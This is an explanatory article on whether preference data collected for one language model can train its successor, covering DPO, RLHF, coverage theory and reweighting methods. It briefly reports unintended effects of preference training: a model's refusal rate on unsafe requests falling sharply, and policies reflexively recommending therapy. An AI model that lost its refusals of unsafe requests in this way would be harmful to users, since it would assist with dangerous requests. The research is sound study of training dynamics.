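# Reusing preference data across language models: what carries over and what must be bought again

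## What preference data consists of and how models are trained on it

Preference data records judgements about the output of language models. Each entry contains a request, two answers and a note of which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a paid annotator, a user of the product or another language model, whose judgements are called AI feedback. Developers use this data in post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on the comparisons.

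Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that no such check exists for the pace or plot of a story. Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that picking the better of two answers is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

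### One preference pair and how its parts age

HelpSteer3-Preference is a set of 40,476 comparisons that the chip maker NVIDIA released in March 2025, along with the instructions its annotators worked from. The instructions include an invented example about the European football championship. The prompt is "Who won the Euro 2024". Response 1 names Spain but puts the final in Munich on 13 July. Response 2 names England, with the final in Berlin on 14 July. Spain beat England in Berlin on 14 July, so Response 1 contains two errors and Response 2 only one. NVIDIA told annotators to rank Response 1 higher anyway, because the user asked who won.

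A preference pair in the usual sense consists of the prompt, the two responses and the label, here "Response 1 is better". The label depends on the labelling instructions, without which a careful annotator could have counted errors and chosen England.

Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with a separate option for rejecting both. NVIDIA kept the three judgements closest to one another, dropped the pair if those lay more than two steps apart, and otherwise used their rounded average as the label. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between annotators (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but they measured it after this filtering, so the raw judgements must have agreed less. Most training then discards the strength of the preference. For example, NVIDIA's *Source code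 for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, a script that prepares the data for training, keeps only which response won.

The four parts go out of date at different speeds. Responses probably go out of date fastest, because they show what particular models could do at a particular time. NVIDIA drew its responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Wang and colleagues describe the models behind two older datasets, HH-RLHF from 2022 and Open Assistant from 2023, as relatively weak by the standards of May 2025. A pair is stale when its preferred response is worse overall than what the current model writes.

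Prompts stay useful for longer. People will keep asking who won Euro 2024, and the answer will not change. But a collection of prompts can fall behind what users want. Some of NVIDIA's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those users kept their requests simple because they expected little of the model. NVIDIA also told annotators to skip any task "beyond model capability", which covered opening a web page, looking at an image and knowing today's date. Many assistants can now do all of these, but the dataset contains no comparisons for them.

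A label compares two fixed texts, so a better model does not make it wrong. "Spain" will still be a better answer than "England" in 2030. Lambert stresses that the preferred response need only be better than the alternative shown, and may itself be wrong, as it is here. However, a label can become wrong when the facts change. Another example in NVIDIA's instructions concerns how often Spain has won the tournament. "Three times" was correct until Spain won again in July 2024, so training on a label from that June that prefers "three" to "four" would now teach a model the wrong answer.

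The instructions given to annotators change whenever a developer changes what it wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI revised its instructions while developing InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. Annotators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in the final evaluation. The same useful but unreliable answer could therefore win under the first set of instructions and lose under the second. OpenAI later wrote the Model Spec, a public description of desired behaviour. According to *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, published by RTInsights, OpenAI intended it as guidance for labellers and planned to keep updating it.

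Annotators' preferences drift during and after labelling, even when their instructions stay the same. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, calls this a problem for the practice of collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly. He also notes that outsiders normally never see a laboratory's labelling instructions. Anyone who inherits old preference pairs may therefore be unable to find out which rules the annotators followed.

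### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair supplies an ordering, and training needs a number to improve. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

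$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The Elo system for rating chess players amounts to fitting this model one game at a time, as the *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences explains.

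Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Scores can rank the answers to one prompt, but they do not show whether any answer is good in absolute terms. The model also simplifies how people choose. Lambert lists several ways real preferences break its assumptions: they depend on framing, they can be circular when the choice is complex (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), and they reduce many qualities, such as honesty, tone and length, to one number.

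A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number in place of a next word. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred ("winning") response, $y_l$ for the other and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, they adjust the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

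Suppose the reward model gives the Spain answer 2.0 and the England answer 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% chance of the observed label, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.70, and training would strongly push the Spain score up and the England score down.

### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs by way of those scores. The model in training, or policy, is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. It writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the parameters $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the goal, which in compact notation is

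$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \bar{r}_\phi(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term, $\bar{r}_\phi(\theta)$, is the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty preserves variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second effect matters for reuse because a reward model fitted to old responses may be accurate only on text similar to them.

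In this procedure, the policy trains on responses it has just written, not on those in the dataset. The annotators' judgements affect it only through the scores given to these new responses, which no annotator has read.

### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It pursues the same objective with, in the words of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "literally the same data". The derivation begins with a known result. For any reward function $r$, the policy that best satisfies the objective above is

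$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

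Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a response under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

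Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response is under the policy than under the frozen reference model, so the loss is not lower merely because the preferred response was likely from the start. When the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, both ratios initially equal one and every pair has a loss of about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1.

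Each DPO training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down, with a stronger push on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. The objective depends only on the margin between the two. Lambert describes a common side effect in which both probabilities fall, the rejected response's by more, leaving more probability for text outside the dataset. He also reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is simple.

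DPO therefore trains a model directly on the texts in the dataset, whoever wrote them. In the standard recipe, the reference model writes both responses in each pair. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to reuse public datasets instead, often without access to the model that wrote the responses. When that model is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses alone and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

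Neither loss has a term for where a response came from, so a developer can compute either loss on any pair of texts, regardless of age or source. Reuse is therefore technically possible, but how much a model gains from it is uncertain.

### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, and off-policy otherwise. Strictly, this means that each update to the policy makes all earlier responses slightly off-policy. Almost no dataset of human comparisons is on-policy in this strict sense, because annotators need days or weeks and the model changes in the meantime.

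Practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert explains that, for preference data, it means the responses came from "the current family of models", such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used the term even more loosely, for a pool in which the model in training had written some of the responses and other models the rest. The preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, was off-policy in every sense, because the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

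Both terms describe the source of the responses, not who judged them or when. Responses that the policy has just written are on-policy even if the reward model scoring them was trained on comparisons judged three years ago.

### How far a successor is from its predecessor

How closely an old dataset matches a new model depends on what the developer has replaced. The smallest change is moving to the next checkpoint in the same series. Vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks according to Lambert. A team that trains on each batch as it arrives has a slightly different model before the next one comes.

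A larger change is a new post-training run on the same base model, with a new recipe or new data. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are a rough example, since both were trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, though by different organisations. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models built on the two differ in ability, so a shared base does not make two models interchangeable.

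A new base model means the developer has repeated pre-training as well, as Google did between Gemma and Gemma 2. A move to a new model family, such as from Mistral's models to Microsoft's Phi, can change the architecture, the training corpus and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes. Old preference pairs are plain text, so they can still be used with a new tokenizer. Old reward models are harder to reuse. Malik and colleagues confined their reinforcement learning experiments to reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

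Lambert's loose definition of on-policy clearly covers the next checkpoint and excludes a new model family. It is less clear whether the definition covers a new base model sold under the old name, which is the case developers face with each new generation.

Developers training a new model must decide whether to reuse preferences collected for its predecessor or collect new ones. They can collect new comparisons of responses written by the new model, which are called on-policy data. Lambert favours this approach but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". Developers can also train the new model on the old pairs unchanged, on the view that a sound comparison is instructive whoever wrote the responses. A compromise is to train a reward model on the old comparisons and use it to score the new model's responses.

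## The case for collecting new preferences for every model

Teams that buy comparisons usually want them to cover responses from the latest checkpoints of the model they are training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes the idea that such data is better as "an important assumption" of the whole collection process. He reasons that models write differently, so comparisons of responses from a closely related model are more reliable for the text that training will produce. He exempts the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, because that stage does not contrast two responses.

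The need for new preferences is thinly documented. As evidence, Lambert cites RewardBench 2 and the reports on early Claude models and Llama 2, whose developers kept training as new comparisons arrived. But each round also added more data, so we can't tell from those reports how much of the benefit came from the data being new and how much from having more of it. Direct tests have given mixed results. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that on-policy pairs helped some models more than off-policy pairs did and helped others less. The best argument for collecting new preferences comes from the mechanics of training.

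### Which probabilities an old pair can change

Take a single preference pair and write $m = \beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)$ for the margin inside the DPO loss. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out on differentiating with respect to the policy's parameters. This leaves the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

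$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ makes the update larger for wrongly ranked pairs. The bracket sets the update's direction and contains only terms for the two responses in the pair.

The effect on all other responses is easiest to see in a model with one free parameter $\theta_y$ per response, where $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. Raising $\log\pi(y_w)$ on its own would raise $\theta_w$ and lower every parameter in proportion to that response's probability. Lowering $\log\pi(y_l)$ raises every parameter in the same proportions, so these two side effects cancel. Each step therefore raises $\theta_w$, lowers $\theta_l$ by the same amount and leaves every other parameter unchanged. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*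 (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) analyses DPO in this setting. In its formula, a response's update is a sum over the pairs that contain it, each weighted by the chance of drawing that pair, so a response that appears in no pair gets no update.

NVIDIA's question about who won Euro 2024 can serve as an example. Suppose the successor model has four possible answers:

- A gives the correct winner, city and date, then three paragraphs of tournament history. The model writes it 70% of the time.
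- B gives the same correct facts in one sentence, 29% of the time.
- C names Spain but gets the city and date wrong, 0.5% of the time.
- D names England, 0.5% of the time.

In the old pair, C beats D. We suppose that users of the successor would prefer B to A. If training on the old pair raises the odds of C to D from 1:1 to 9:1, it triples C's weight and divides D's by three. The table shows the result after rescaling beside the effect of an equally large update on a new pair in which B beats A.

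| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| After the old pair (C beats D) | 69.5% | 28.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| After a fresh pair (B beats A) | 21.0% | 78.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, training on the old pair lowers its loss from 0.693 to about 0.589, so the run appears to be working, but A is still 2.4 times as likely as B. Training on the fresh pair makes B the usual answer. The fresh pair is also easy to obtain, since two independent samples from the successor give one A and one B about 41% of the time, compared with one C and one D about once in 20,000 tries.

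Longer training on the old pair makes the policy worse. Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer C to D, and training continues until the policy's implied rewards match that rate. With $\beta$ at 0.1, C ends up with 99.7% of the probability, while the ratio of A to B stays at 70 to 29. Because the parameters of A and B don't change, training in effect scores both midway between C and D, although both are better than C. This is an extreme case, with a single pair and training to convergence, but it shows why training on an old pair can be worse than not using it at all.

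A real model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Once the two responses in a pair diverge, the model is choosing tokens in two different contexts, so the side effects described above no longer cancel. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) finds that when training pushes a token's probability down, much of the lost probability goes to whichever token was already the most likely, and most other tokens also lose probability. The paper calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

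In the example with four answers, one gradient step of size 1 that only pushes D down raises A from 70% to about 78% and cuts B from 29% to about 21%. The model's most likely answer becomes even more likely, and in this case it is the wrong one. Off-policy pairs are especially prone to this, because another model wrote the rejected response and the successor probably gives it a low probability. Ren and Sutherland use the effect to explain why long off-policy DPO runs lower the probability of almost every response they tracked, including the preferred ones. They add that the effect is more complicated in practice, where upward and downward pushes act together.

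### What changes when responses share parameters

One objection is that real networks don't have a separate parameter for each answer. Training on C and D changes weights the network also uses to write A and B, so a preference learned from poor answers may carry over to good ones.

Suppose we change the example so that a single parameter controls how strongly the model favours brief answers, and C is briefer than D. Raising the odds of C to D from 1 to 9 now multiplies the weight of every brief answer by nine relative to the long ones. B's probability rises from 29% to about 78%, almost exactly the same as with the fresh pair.

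In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) obtained this kind of transfer in a simulation. They described 100 responses by 16 numerical features, made the reward depend on those features, and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. DPO still raised the best response's probability, while lowering the probability of the preferred responses in the data. This worked because the 50 responses together varied along all 16 features, so the comparisons contained enough information to score the rest.

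Training on old preference pairs does not guarantee this. If C happened to be longer than D, the same training would raise A to about 95% and leave B with about 4%. The annotator chose C because it names Spain and may never have considered length. The effect on the successor's answers therefore depends on incidental differences between two old texts, and on which of those differences the network learns.

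Experiments on real networks confirm that preference training can make the preferred response less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt, using preferred and rejected responses of one token each. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. They explain that a network represents each token as a vector, and the update moves the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction can favour a token with the opposite meaning.

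The same team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences for refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. These results show that training can change a model's behavior in the wrong direction because its parameters are shared across responses, but they aren't evidence against old data in particular. The problem came from pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, and new pairs can have the same problem. Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by filtering out such pairs.

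### What coverage theory requires of the data

Whether old comparisons contain enough information about new responses is a question of coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents what the trained policy is likely to write. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the dataset produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the strict version that Song and colleagues use, called global coverage, there must be a constant $C$ such that

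$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

Every possible response has some policy that always produces it, so the condition requires the source to produce each one with probability at least $1/C$.

Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, DPO guarantees nothing about the resulting policy. Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model generates only two. DPO fits the implied rewards of those two almost perfectly but sets both slightly too low, so the policy gives them slightly less than all of its probability and the rest goes to the third response. The penalty for diverging from the reference model is then infinite, yet the DPO loss stays near its minimum because it is computed only on responses in the dataset. The converse problem is that a good response missing from the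 dataset has "zero gradient signal", according to the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

RLHF needs less because it samples from the policy during training. If the policy drifts towards the third response, that response appears in the samples and the penalty applies to it. If the reward model's scores have an upper limit, the penalty keeps the policy within a fixed distance of the reference model, so the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the rewards on the dataset's own responses. $C$ is smaller for RLHF, but Song and colleagues warn that it can still be very large.

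Real language models give every text some probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealisation. The practical question is how large the constant becomes when a predecessor wrote the data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, measure how well one policy $\pi$ covers another policy $\tilde\pi$ by an average:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde\pi \mid \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tilde\pi}\left[\frac{\tilde\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

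The coverage coefficient is 1 when the two policies are identical. If the predecessor wrote C 70% of the time, D 29%, and A and B 0.5% each, its coefficient for the successor is about 115. Huang and colleagues quote a guarantee for a modified form of DPO in which the error grows in proportion to this coefficient and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. To guarantee the same error, a developer would need about 13,000 times as many of the predecessor's pairs as of the successor's own. This is a worst-case bound, and the real disadvantage may be far smaller. The modified method also needs the data to cover only the policy it aims for, so not all offline training requires the global coverage that plain DPO does.

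Fresh data has a further advantage, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, set out to explain. When a developer trains on one batch of on-policy pairs, the policy moves closer to the target. Its next responses then cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the permitted distance from the target, and $R$ for the furthest the target might lie from the starting model. Apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

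$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

With poor coverage, an offline learner needs more data at every level of precision, while an on-policy learner needs more mainly to get started. In the worst case, $C$ grows like $e^R$. With $R$ at 10, the multiplier on $1/\varepsilon^2$ is about 22,000 offline and 100 on-policy. Kim and colleagues state that when another language model wrote the responses, that model's coverage is the relevant one.

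Their proof covers a simplified class of models and an unfavourable starting policy, and it assumes that the judge's labels follow the true preferences. With a flawed AI judge, the policy converges on the judge's preferences instead. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a fixed set of responses, chosen in advance to vary in every relevant direction. An earlier model's ordinary output is unlikely to vary in this way, since nobody chose it for variety.

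Coverage theory supports collecting fresh responses more strongly than it supports collecting fresh labels. In the form of RLHF that Song and colleagues analyse, the policy writes new responses, but the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. They also propose a hybrid of DPO that uses new, unlabelled responses only to compute the penalty. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid won 50.5% of GPT-4's judgements, against 44.4% for DPO. Anyone arguing for new labels as well must show that old judgements are a poor guide to new responses.

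### Why labels on old mistakes may not help

A comparison records a judgement about the faults in two particular responses. In the Euro 2024 pair, the annotator judged that naming the wrong winner was worse than getting the city and date wrong. A newer model that gets all three right needs guidance on other things, such as how much history to include, but nobody compared answers on that. As models improve, their remaining mistakes also become harder to spot. An annotator can reject "England" at a glance, but may need an hour to find the flawed step in a long proof.

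While collecting the HH-RLHF data, Anthropic found that its reward models became less reliable at high scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) attributes this to a shortage of comparisons between good responses. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to training reward models on the initial model's output, which is mostly low-reward text.

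Anthropic's remedy was to train the best policy it could, have crowdworkers compare that policy's responses, add the comparisons to the existing data, train new reward models and policies, and repeat. A reward model trained on all the data agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons of responses from the earliest models. Agreement fell to 70% when the responses were the best of several samples, and to 67% when they came from the newest policies. Good responses are evidently harder to tell apart, so a reward model's accuracy on old responses overstates its accuracy on new ones. Agreement may also have fallen because the crowdworkers were less consistent when comparing good responses, in which case new labels are noisier than old ones.

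Anthropic's harmlessness data showed what to avoid but contained almost no examples of an excellent reply, such as one that explains why a request is dangerous and tries to dissuade the user. Anthropic wanted to explore how the model could fail, so it asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of its two replies. Some of the policies trained with this data recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected this.

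Anthropic also tested whether fresh data helped when the amount of data stayed the same. It trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models, and another using a mixture of the same size, drawn in equal parts from the earliest models, best-of-several sampling and the newest policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The result supports collecting new comparisons as a model improves, but a third of the mixture still came from the earliest models.

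## The case for reusing old preference pairs

The argument for reuse starts from the assumption, made by Rafailov and colleagues as in the Bradley–Terry model, that a hidden reward function produces the labels. That function does not contain any language model's probabilities, so a comparison from 2023 is evidence about the same reward function that a developer wants to satisfy in 2026, provided that the facts and the labelling instructions still hold.

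Replacing the model changes the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula for the best policy, but not the reward $r$. If the old comparisons revealed $r$ for every possible response, nobody would need new labels. But annotators saw only some responses, and the dispute over reuse is about how far their judgements apply to the responses a better model writes.

Reusing preference pairs may also save money. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes small models trained on text with markers showing whether a reward function had scored each sentence as good or bad. A comment below the post points out that the annotation cost is constant and "can be amortized over many training runs". Once the text has scores, trying another training setting costs no more than ordinary pre-training, whereas RLHF requires scoring new responses in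 every run. The comment was about repeated experiments with machine-made scores. Human labels cost more, so reusing them could save more, but only if they still improve the next model.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Amazon, where translation systems handle millions of text segments a month. Human editors correct some of the output, and each correction gives a preference pair in which the edited translation is preferred to the raw one. Amazon replaces its systems periodically and considers it too expensive to collect new corrections for every model.

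Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *WPO* that a policy may also learn things from other models' high-quality responses that it would not discover by sampling from itself. Sun and colleagues found some support for this. Training on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, raised the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Training on Zephyr's own responses raised it by only 5.6 points. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained more from its own responses (9.5 points) than from UltraFeedback (3.1 points).

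Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the stage of training. A model with little preference training benefits from varied responses, and later it benefits more from good responses close to its own. Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning, which is also where many successor models start. However, Sun and colleagues relabelled every pair with the same preference model, so their experiment tested old responses with new labels.

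### Learning from responses worse than the model's own

A successor can probably already write most of its predecessor's good responses, so the predecessor is a less promising source of new ideas than a different or stronger model. But a preferred response may not need to be better than what the successor would write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two weak responses can improve a stronger model.

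In one experiment, all responses by models rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct were removed from UltraFeedback, and two Llama models were trained on the remaining pairs. DPO raised the 3B model's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, and the 8B model's from 63.9 to 64.5. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses from the same pairs lowered their averages to 54.0 and 56.1, respectively.

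A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it wrote an average of 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it instead to imitate the three-heading responses reduced the average from 5.9 to 4.4. The pairs taught the model that more headings were better, just as old pairs taught brevity in the earlier example where all brief answers shared one parameter. They did not teach it how many headings were too many, and a person who prefers three to two would probably not want 81.

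Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They represent the correct solution, the student and two teachers as directions in space. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarity of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher to the correct direction. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers improves it when

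$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, N$$

Here $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. In high dimensions $N$ is usually close to zero, so even two poor teachers can help. But the left side shrinks as the student improves, because the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ falls from 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.10 at 0.95. The multiplier on $N$ nearly doubles over the same range. In this simplified setting, the same pairs therefore become less useful, though not useless, as the student improves.

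On a larger scale, Geng and colleagues trained the fine-tuned precursor of Tülu 3 8B to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model's average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, about the same as when it was trained on Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models. The gain was only 2.1 points when the preferred responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the model being trained.

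These results support training on weak pairs, but they make old human labels look less valuable. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger Qwen model's responses were better without having anyone judge them, and GPT-4o agreed about 80% of the time. A developer can generate such pairs at any time without annotators. Old human judgements are more valuable where model size is a poor guide to preference, for example on whether a translation follows a company's style guide.

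### Weighting pairs by the current policy

DPO counts all pairs equally, whether or not the policy would ever write the responses. Zhou and colleagues introduced weighted preference optimization (WPO) in 2024 to give more influence to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. They derive the weights from a thought experiment. Suppose the current policy writes two responses to a prompt from the dataset. If the dataset contains a comparison of exactly those two texts, keep the pair with its label, and otherwise discard it. After enough repetitions, each pair appears in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Weighting the old pairs by that product gives the same result without any sampling:

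$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(y_w)\,w(y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad w(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Training treats the weights as constants at each step, so the policy cannot lower the loss by making them smaller. In the Euro 2024 example, the successor wrote answer A 70% of the time, B 29%, and C and D 0.5% each. A pair made of A and B would get about 8,000 times the weight of the old pair, C and D. The weighting would nearly remove the harm from the old pair, but it would not supply the missing comparison of A and B.

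These weights are too extreme to use for long responses. If the policy gives each token of one 100-token response a probability of 0.5, and each token of another 0.4, the first response is about five billion times as likely as the second. Zhou and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0.4. They also divide each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, so that the policy's own responses get roughly equal weights even on prompts where its probabilities are spread over many tokens. As a result, the method used in practice adjusts the data much less than the derivation suggests.

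Zhou and colleagues tested WPO on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Compared with DPO, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a model based on Mistral 7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by both, while weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. An old pair may therefore be most useful when its rejected response contains a mistake that the successor still makes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO did not remove the need for new data. Plain DPO on a mixture that included Llama's own responses reached 44.2%.

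WPO also leaves out how likely the source model was to write each response. Responses typical of the source are over-represented in the dataset, so the standard statistical correction divides the policy's probability by the source's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO's weights are correct only if the source was equally likely to write every response. Even so, WPO consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

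### Correcting for the model that wrote the responses

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces regret-based preference optimization (RePO), which includes the source model in the score of each response. RePO assumes that people judge an unfinished answer by where they expect it to lead. Regret is how much worse the expected outcome is when the source model takes the next step and then finishes the answer than when the best policy writes the rest. RePO favors responses with low regret.

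For a step $o_t$ in an answer by a source model $\mu$, they prove that the negative of the regret is

$$s_t = \alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t)} \;-\; \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

where every probability depends on the text so far and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The logarithm is the same quantity that DPO uses. The divergence adds up how far the source model departs from the best policy over the rest of the answer. DPO omits it, which amounts to assuming that the policy in training wrote the data.

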